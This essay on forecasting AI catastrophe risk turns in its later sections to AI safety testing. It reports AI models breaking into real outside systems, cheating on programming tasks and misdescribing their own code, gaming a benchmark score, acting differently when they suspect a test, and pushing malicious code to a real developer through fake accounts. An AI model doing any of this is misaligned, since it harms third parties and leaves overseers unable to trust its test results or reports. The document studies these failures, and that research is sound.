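Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, deals with vague predictions by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that this method has limits when the prediction is that everyone will die. The method would also give forecasters a bad incentive. If they were promised payment in 2100 for accurate forecasts of human extinction, they could collect only if humanity survived. In that case the most accurate forecast would have been zero, so they should forecast zero whatever they believe.

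Survivors could check a forecast of a smaller catastrophe, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on hundreds of days, anyone can count whether it rained on about a fifth of them, whereas a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 has only one outcome to check. Suppose the right estimate is either 0.12% or 20%, and an observer thinks these equally likely. A catastrophe would make her more than 99% sure of the higher figure. If 2100 comes without one, her confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 56%, because the higher figure also made that outcome likely.

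People might instead score forecasters on questions that have already closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, has tried this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

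Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the median forecast beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views of the long-run risks. Asking the best short-range forecasters would therefore reveal very little about the right estimate of catastrophe risk, because they held much the same range of views as the worst.

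The two groups did differ in how well they forecast AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four tests, and specialists had given 24.6%. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters also underestimated progress most over the 18 months to October 2026, and that specialists did better but also underestimated it. This is a reason to trust specialists more about how fast AI will improve. It bears on catastrophe risk only so far as the two groups disagree about that risk because they disagree about speed, and most of their disagreement is about something else.

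AI forecasters don't solve this problem either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026. The institute now asks four leading models how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. In September their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) observes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' performance declines as questions become less ordinary. For now, people who consult these models get estimates from four good forecasters that differ by up to a factor of five, and they are no better able to choose between them than they were with human forecasters.

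### Models and past cases

Researchers who study long-term decisions, including Vincent Marchau and the RAND Corporation policy researcher Robert Lempert, speak of "deep uncertainty" when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that links actions to their consequences, the probabilities of the main unknowns in that model, or the value of the possible outcomes.

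Forecasters of AI risk disagree about how to model the future even when they share the same data. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot survey with the institute because people disagreed so much about what its measurements implied. Some specialists expect progress to accelerate enormously if AI systems become able to do AI research, while others doubt it. To find out where forecasters disagreed, METR and the institute asked eight specialists and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical results.

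One way to make a model explicit is to break it into steps. Hadshar, in a summary of the tournament written with the institute, sets out figures from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who looked ahead to 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build, at reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that plan strategically, and an 80% chance that they will then have strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to the next step, that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones which do but look attractive anyway. The last step, with 65%, is that some of these systems will go on to seek power on a scale that does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is

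0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%.

Someone who accepts everything except the third figure, and puts 10% there, gets about 3%.

People can even agree on the inputs and disagree about the output. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent steps, and each step is equally likely to have a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Averaging over this uncertainty gives 50% for each step and 12.5% for the whole chain. But in seven of the eight possible combinations, the chance of catastrophe is 8.1% or less, and in the eighth it is 72.9%. Bates uses this kind of reasoning in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* to argue that averages mislead when the uncertainty is very wide. He puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks we more likely than not live in a world where it is under 3%. He may be right that most possible worlds are fairly safe. Still, anyone betting on the chain in this example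 should use 12.5%, because that figure includes the one dangerous combination.

Past cases are no easier to agree on. A formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is m/(n + m + 1). The answer depends heavily on what one counts as a trial. The table applies the formula to human extinction, using round numbers.

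| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each year since modern humans appeared | 300,000 | 0.02% by 2100 |
| Each year since the Industrial Revolution began | 250 | 23% by 2100 |
| Each technology that changed the world | 20 | 4.5% for the next one |

All three rows apply the same formula to the same fact, that humanity is still here, and none should be taken as an estimate of the risk from AI. Humanity's survival is weak evidence, since any species that looks back over its history will find that it has survived so far.

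People who disagree about AI make choices of this kind, though seldom so explicitly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. Both patterns are real, but choosing between them requires knowing whether advanced AI is more like a new technology or a new species, which is much of what the two groups were arguing about.

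### What counts as a catastrophe

The argument's third premise wrongly treats all these disagreements as having the same effect on scoring. Two forecasters who disagree about whether humans are in the position of the mammoths would still agree in 2100, if they were still alive, on whose forecast had been closer. They meet the same-scale condition because they would rank the estimates alike if they knew everything relevant, but they can't yet tell which estimate ranks higher.

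Further evidence would not settle a dispute about what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that by 2100 a small group has used AI to set up a permanent dictatorship without killing large numbers of people. A forecaster who counts this as a catastrophe will think that an estimate of 30% was better than one of 1%, and a forecaster who doesn't will think the opposite, even though both know the same facts.

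Definitions of AI catastrophe vary widely in practice. The top level of the severity scale that MIT FutureTech gave to experts includes more than a million deaths, but also a total surveillance state and the collapse of democracy around the world. In a late 2025 survey that used this scale, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. A few months later, the specialists on the institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, but that estimate was for the death of more than 10% of the world's people.

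The table shows how the median estimates for 2050 differ by event. The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which is based on a survey of its panel in May and June 2026. The other rows come from the 2022 tournament.

| Event caused by AI by 2050 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% |
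| More than 10% of people die within five years | 5% | 0.73% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | 1.1% | 0.03% |

Even one person's estimate can change its meaning as others repeat it. Axios describes Amodei's figure as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while the institute, introducing its AI forecasts, calls it a 25% chance of human extinction.

A group can restore the same-scale condition by agreeing on a definition before anyone gives a number, as the tournament did, but the definition may still be hard to apply. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning a million continuous years with fewer than a million people alive or with a world economy below a trillion dollars a year. This definition is unambiguous, but nobody could confirm such a collapse for a million years.

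Members may also find that the agreed definition leaves out what they care about most. There is deep uncertainty about values even for extreme outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, and noted that not every participant would regard this as bad.

### Whether discussion brings people together

If people could recognise better estimates when they heard the reasons for them, discussion should move them, as it moved the visitors to the French science festival. The tournament was built to give them every chance. Its forecasters worked through four stages, refined their forecasts and reasons in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Since nobody could wait for the outcomes, the long-range questions rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. These are the median forecasts for AI at the end, from 88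 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain alive | Specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this hard to explain if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people were looking for support for what they already believed, which carried less risk of embarrassment when no outcome was going to prove them wrong. As evidence, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts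 about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts were. This evidence concerns only one side, but superforecasters were also unlikely to be embarrassed by an outcome in 2100, and some of them may have been protecting a belief that the world rarely changes much.

Some readers suspected that the tournament's participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues ran a study in April and May 2023, partly to test this. Their sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, and the worried group consisted of specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement. The two groups read, forecast and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

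The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the movement was unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The visitors who discussed the Linda puzzle had moved much further in a few minutes.

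This study was small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so some stubbornness is to be expected. Scientists who test their rival theories together don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

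The study is more informative about what the two groups disagreed on. Each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the problem. They also hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the worried group. Someone who held both of the sceptics' median views could put the risk of catastrophe, if such AI arrived, at no more than 0.12%/0.90, or about 0.13%. For the worried group's figures, the limit is about 23%. These limits are only approximate, because the medians come from different people.

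They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing every human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a large fall in population or well-being, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

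The lasting gap between the two groups is less strange than a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes it look. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under this theorem, rational people must reach the same estimate if they started with the same prior beliefs and their current estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. But the assumption of identical priors is doubtful, and the two groups plainly started with different ones. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to tell whose priors are better, which someone would need to recognise the right estimate.

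### What people can still recognise

The second premise of the argument has held up well so far. Nobody can tell how accurate a proposed probability is just by looking at it, and months of discussion didn't make people behave as if they could. But people can recognise some things about an estimate when somebody proposes it.

People can recognise when an estimate contradicts the same person's other beliefs. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered a further survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrived by 2070. Anyone who holds both views has to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% or less, because 1% of any higher probability would exceed 0.225%.

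By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer thought AGI that unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2047 as the median year if so. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047. A forecaster who accepts this and still believes the 1% has to raise the estimate of extinction by 2100 to at least 0.4%. The two surveys defined AGI a little differently, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight, but everyone in the group can see that the forecaster must change something.

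This check partly restores the readable-on-proposal condition, because it lets a group throw out some candidates but not rank the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters, each considering a question about the near future that has a 20% chance of a "yes". One puts the risk of catastrophe at 6.2% after a yes and 29.7% after a no, for an overall risk of 25%. The other puts it at 3.37% after a yes and 0.41% after a no, for an overall risk of 1%. Both forecasters are coherent, even though one's estimate is 25 times the other's.

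People can also recognise a flaw in an argument without knowing the true number. If Carlsmith had multiplied his four figures and got 30%, any reader with a calculator could have corrected him. People can check the tournament's arguments in the same way. Some forecasters doubted that AI could cause extinction because millions of people live in remote places and would take a lot of resources to reach. Others replied that an AI system might destroy them without pursuing them, for example by changing the planet's temperature. Someone who had assumed that an AI would need to hunt people down one by one can see at once that this reply matters.

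People do seem to have something like a shared set of arguments, since Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups understood each other's reasoning. They also partly meet the condition that everyone can recognise a better answer once someone proposes it, because a member who points out a bad step can often convince the rest. But an argument in which nobody has found a flaw may still be weak. The worried group was willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Both could agree that a chain of reasoning had no obvious mistake and still draw very different risk estimates from it.

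The remaining reply, which has some support, is that people may come to recognise a better estimate as evidence accumulates, even if they can't now. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, as AI kept improving, the institute's panel raised its estimate of how much AI would matter by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 in nine months. That is much more convergence than four months of argument produced in 2022, although it concerns AI's overall impact, not its dangers.

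Harford thinks smaller, observable losses of money or life might also tell us something about the larger risks, which is part of why the institute's AI forecasters estimate them too. Specialists on the panel estimated that, if an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage occurs by 2050, there is a 25% chance that the first one will come by 2031. Tests of AI systems should help as well. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Worried and sceptical people can both accept this finding, since they disagree about later systems.

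However, the evidence that arrives soon would not settle the matter. Rosenberg and colleagues had both groups look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The questions that mattered most to one group were also often of little interest to the other.

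So evidence restores the readable-on-proposal condition late and in small amounts, and it may not push estimates in any obvious direction. AI progress since 2022 has outrun the forecasts, but the panel's specialists in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for the tournament's specialists. These were different people answering slightly different questions, so the gap may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Still, the figures don't show faster progress leading specialists to higher estimates.

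### An answer nobody can recognise, or no answer at all

There can be a right answer even if nobody can recognise it. Landemore's jar holds a definite number of beans, although nobody can empty it to count them. Similarly, once a group has fixed a definition of catastrophe and a date, the catastrophe will either happen by then or not. Every estimate then has an error, although nobody can calculate it yet, so averaging a varied group's estimates may help, as it does when people guess the weight of an ox. This is a reason to keep collecting estimates and evidence.

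Some versions of the question may have no right answer. If the members mean different things by "catastrophe", they are estimating different events, and the average of their numbers isn't an estimate of any of them. The question is also incomplete if the answer depends on what people decide to do. The three participants who lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention were responding to a change in the risk itself. Some members of the 2026 panel likewise thought that early disasters would lead governments to act before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. A group choosing a policy needs to know the risk under each policy, which a single overall figure doesn't show. In both cases the group should fix its question before combining answers.

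A harder doubt is whether there is a single right estimate to recognise. The forecast that scores best will be 100% if the event happens and 0% if it doesn't, but by "the right estimate" people usually mean the probability that today's evidence supports. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one probability. If it doesn't, people with different but reasonable starting points could properly say 0.5% and 5%, and a group would have no single best-supported number to find. Some of their forecasts would still turn out closer than others, because the event will either happen or not.

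Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by appealing to the frequency of similar past events or to a well-tested theory. Neither is available for extinction by AI, which leaves only the forecaster's own judgment. They accept that evidence about such risks will be speculative, because by the time it is concrete it may be too late, but they object to presenting speculation as a measurement. They think governments should prefer policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

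Their description of where the numbers come from fits the evidence from the forecasting studies. Their policy advice is more doubtful, because if nobody can show that the risk is 20%, nobody can show that it is negligible either. A government that adopts only policies suited to a negligible risk is in effect relying on the low estimate. Defenders of forecasting add that stating a probability at least makes people accountable, since others can track who is repeatedly wrong.

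How much it matters whether anyone can recognise the right estimate depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and people would accept its drawbacks for a reduction of more than 0.1 percentage points. Then the rule is worth having if the risk is above 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% will want the rule and someone who puts it at 0.12% won't, so they can't avoid arguing about the estimate. If the drawbacks were a hundredth as large, the threshold would be 0.01%, and both would want the rule.

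Researchers on deep uncertainty therefore often look for policies that do reasonably well across the range of plausible futures, rather than the best policy for a single estimate. Some participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study reasoned this way. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying and a 25% chance of it called for the same policy response, because both were "too damn high".

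## Parts of the AI risk question where proposals can be checked

People who judge AI catastrophe risk put a number on the whole risk, think of ways things could go wrong, look for failures in existing systems, propose safety measures and choose policies. In each of these jobs somebody proposes answers to a group, so the four conditions of shared scoring may hold for one job and fail for another. The ratings in the table are rough.

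| Task | Same scale | Correct scale | Readable on proposal | Common menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a way things could go wrong | Mostly | Mostly | Whether it could happen: often. How likely it is: no | Mostly |
| Finding a failure in a given system | Mostly | Mostly | A failure: usually. The absence of failures: no | Only for people with access |
| Proposing a safety measure | Partly | Partly | Only after a trial, and only if a good test exists | Mostly, among specialists |
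| Estimating the overall probability | Yes, once people define the event | Yes, once people define the event | No | Yes |
| Choosing a policy | No | Disputed | Costs: partly. Effect on the risk: no | Partly |

A group estimating the probability of AI catastrophe seems to meet the model's other conditions surprisingly well, but it can't search as Hong and Page's agents do if its members can't tell how good an estimate is. Choosing a policy is harder still, because people also disagree about what to give up, such as earlier access to new medicines, to lower the risk.

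The model is most likely to apply to the first two jobs, because people can often recognise a failure or an overlooked danger that they would never have found themselves.

### Looking for failures

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January.

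The first search had stalled, and people who came to the records for another reason continued it. When they read the transcript, they could see that it showed the same kind of failure. This is an example of the baton-passing that Barrett describes, but the same company did both searches, so it supports using different search methods more than involving different people. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

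Outsiders could not have done any of this without the transcripts. OpenAI similarly points out that real user conversations are often the best evidence of how a model behaves, but that companies usually can't share them because they are private. A varied group of searchers is therefore of little use unless it has access to the places where failures might be.

Recognising a failure can also take effort. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheats on programming tasks. The model hardly ever seemed to cheat, and peralice at first thought the automatic grader was mistaken about the few runs it had marked as cheating. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Anyone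 can check this by comparing the two, but a quick reader would have scored the runs wrongly.

Nobody can recognise the absence of failures in the same way. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model that failed that often would pass them all about 5% of the time. At that rate, a model that handles a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 of them. The groups in the earlier experiment on working out rules faced the same asymmetry.

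### Thinking of scenarios

Someone who proposes a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe usually gives a chain of steps, and other people can check whether each step is possible. For example, a power grid engineer can tell AI researchers whether the attack they have in mind would cause a long blackout. She may also know of a weakness they have never heard of, and once she explains it, they can see that their list of possible attacks was incomplete. This is a good reason to ask people from many fields, even if most of them know little about AI.

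However, people who look in unusual places also bring back many bad ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals written by AI agents with papers that human researchers published that year in the same four areas of computing. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals below the human papers, and they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The paper concludes that these were probably weak directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas, and AI agents aren't a varied group of people, so the result doesn't settle much about the grid engineer. It does suggest that a group that searches widely needs a good way to reject bad ideas, just as the diverse group needed one in the example with noisy scores.

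Checking that a scenario is possible doesn't show how probable it is, and added detail can make an improbable scenario more convincing. "Criminals steal an AI model and use it to shut down a power grid during a heatwave" is easier to picture than "somebody uses AI to shut down a power grid", but it can't be more probable, since every case of the first is also a case of the second. A group that accepts whichever scenario seems more convincing will therefore tend to move towards more specific, less probable scenarios.

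A long list of scenarios doesn't by itself give an estimate of the total risk. Suppose a varied group lists 200 scenarios that don't overlap, each with a 0.01% chance. Together they have a 2% chance. If the group overrates each one by only 0.05 percentage points, its total will be 12%, and nobody could notice such a small error in a single scenario. The group could also underestimate the total by leaving out scenarios it hasn't thought of.

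Even a scenario that everybody had missed need not raise a forecaster's estimate of the total risk. She might put the total at 5%, with 3% for the dangers she can name and 2% for those she can't. If someone then shows her a new danger that she puts at 1%, she could raise her total to 6%, or she could count the danger as part of the 2% and stay at 5%. Everyone can see that the scenario is new, but only she knows how much she had already allowed for it.

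### Safety measures with a score

Work on safety measures can depend heavily on having a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and attempts to gain power. They chose these ten because researchers already had standard tests for them.

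Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time. An agent proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model with it. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted its score and code where the other four could see them. This is very close to Hong and Page's relay, because all the agents used the same score, got it soon after making a proposal and could build on one another's methods.

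On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 80% had closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure by taking the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero, even if it closed half the gap on the rest. This made it harder for an agent to win by improving on one test and ignoring the others.

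For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 slightly noisy scores. Still, a relay of searchers can find safety measures if a good test exists.

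Diversity did little to help these agents. Their scores kept rising over a run while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly, and across the ten failures, broader exploration wasn't associated with better results. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either. When Chen and colleagues rejected any method that wasn't novel enough, the resulting methods did as well or better on the benchmarks. In open-ended audits, where an AI tester converses with the model, they did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

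So shared scoring isn't enough to make diversity beat ability. But all five agents were copies of one model, so they may have been too similar for a fair test of Hong and Page's claim. Sharing results did seem to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

The researchers also caught the agents exploiting the score in 39 of 1,601 trials (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky result. Hong and Page's agents can't exploit the score this way, because a point on the circle has the same value every time they check it.

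Chen and colleagues point out that their results may not carry over to research without a clear test, because the agents would have no score to improve. Benchmarks are also only stand-ins for bad behaviour in real use. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests and let AI agents search for methods. A group that did this would still have to judge which failures deserve a test, without a benchmark to score that choice.

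### Safety proposals without a score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research before any test results exist. Since nobody knows which proposals would turn out best, they used the judgments of experienced researchers as the standard.

Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers from different discussion pairs preferred the same one of two proposals. They agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly higher only for judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about, which were 65 of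 353. For these it was 68% after discussion.

The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the choices 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten percentage points. Changing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, which is better evidence that they judged badly. The order doesn't affect which proposal is better, so people can recognise this error without knowing the right answer.

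Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix these problems quickly, as it did for the festival visitors with the Linda puzzle. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which violates the readable-on-proposal condition. In another 21% they weighted importance, novelty and ease differently, or combined them differently, so they weren't using the same scale. More discussion wouldn't necessarily remove these last two kinds of disagreement, which make up almost half of the total.

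The researchers may have had too little time. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would presumably reduce misreading, but it wouldn't show whether an untested technique works. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a paper on how AI agents choose between directions in a long task, observes that judgments of an idea often reverse once somebody carries it out. It therefore scores each choice by its recorded outcome rather than by expert opinion.

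### What agreement between experts shows

How often experts agree is only loosely related to how often they are right, so 77% agreement doesn't mean that they are right about 77% of the time.

Suppose that one proposal in every pair really is better, so when two experts disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on 77% of pairs and are right whenever they agree, their average accuracy is 77% plus half of the remaining 23%, or 88.5%. If they are wrong whenever they agree, it is 11.5%. Agreement of 77% is compatible with any average accuracy between these two figures.

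Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the experts' errors. If the two err independently, and each is right with the same probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.87 this is about 0.77, so the experts would be right more often than they agree. But p = 0.13 gives the same result, because two people who are usually wrong also usually agree. Independence is doubtful here, since all ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they had learned the same mistaken idea of what good research looks like, they would tend to agree even when they were wrong.

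Disagreement is more informative because it limits how accurate the researchers could have been. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, so one of the two was wrong on the other 47%, and their average accuracy was at most 76.5%. This limit holds whether or not their errors were independent, but it assumes that one proposal in each pair was better, which may not be true where researchers weighed novelty and importance differently.

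An AI model that matches the experts 60% of the time may be a worse judge than they are, or it may be right on some of the pairs where they are wrong. TASTE can't distinguish these cases, although the models' sensitivity to order makes the first more likely. TASTE is a good test of whether a model could stand in for the researchers who took part, but finding better judges than those researchers would require a different test.

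### When a model may recognise the test

A benchmark such as Chen and colleagues' measures real behaviour only if a model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this the "silent assumption" behind safety benchmarks. The assumption fails if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, has evidence that this is becoming a practical problem. In the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to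 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model that considers this doesn't necessarily conclude that it is being tested, or act on that conclusion. How much the 96% figure matters depends on how the suspicion affects the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test of one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

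*SayDo* (2026) tests how safely models control robots in simulation. It found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but found no systematic effect of suspecting a test across all the models. In one episode, a model considered that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a substance, and poured it.

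Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate a lot, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate a lot.

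The results show that suspicion of being tested distorts scores by different amounts and in both directions, so nobody can correct a score without studying the particular model and test. The correction also gets harder as suspicion becomes more common. If a model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs remain for comparison, which is too few to be useful. Counting these mentions may also miss some of the effect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on documents about how tests work made models score as safer even though they never mentioned a test.

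Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic found that this awareness had influenced some concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company didn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

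Experts can therefore score the same test results differently. In a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code past a real developer uninvolved in the test. Newer models did better in later experiments. According to the technology site XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. A safety measure that works and one that only teaches models to recognise tests could produce the same score.

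A group can often still recognise a failure when someone finds one, but it has less reason to believe a clean result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when a model says it believes the setting is simulated.

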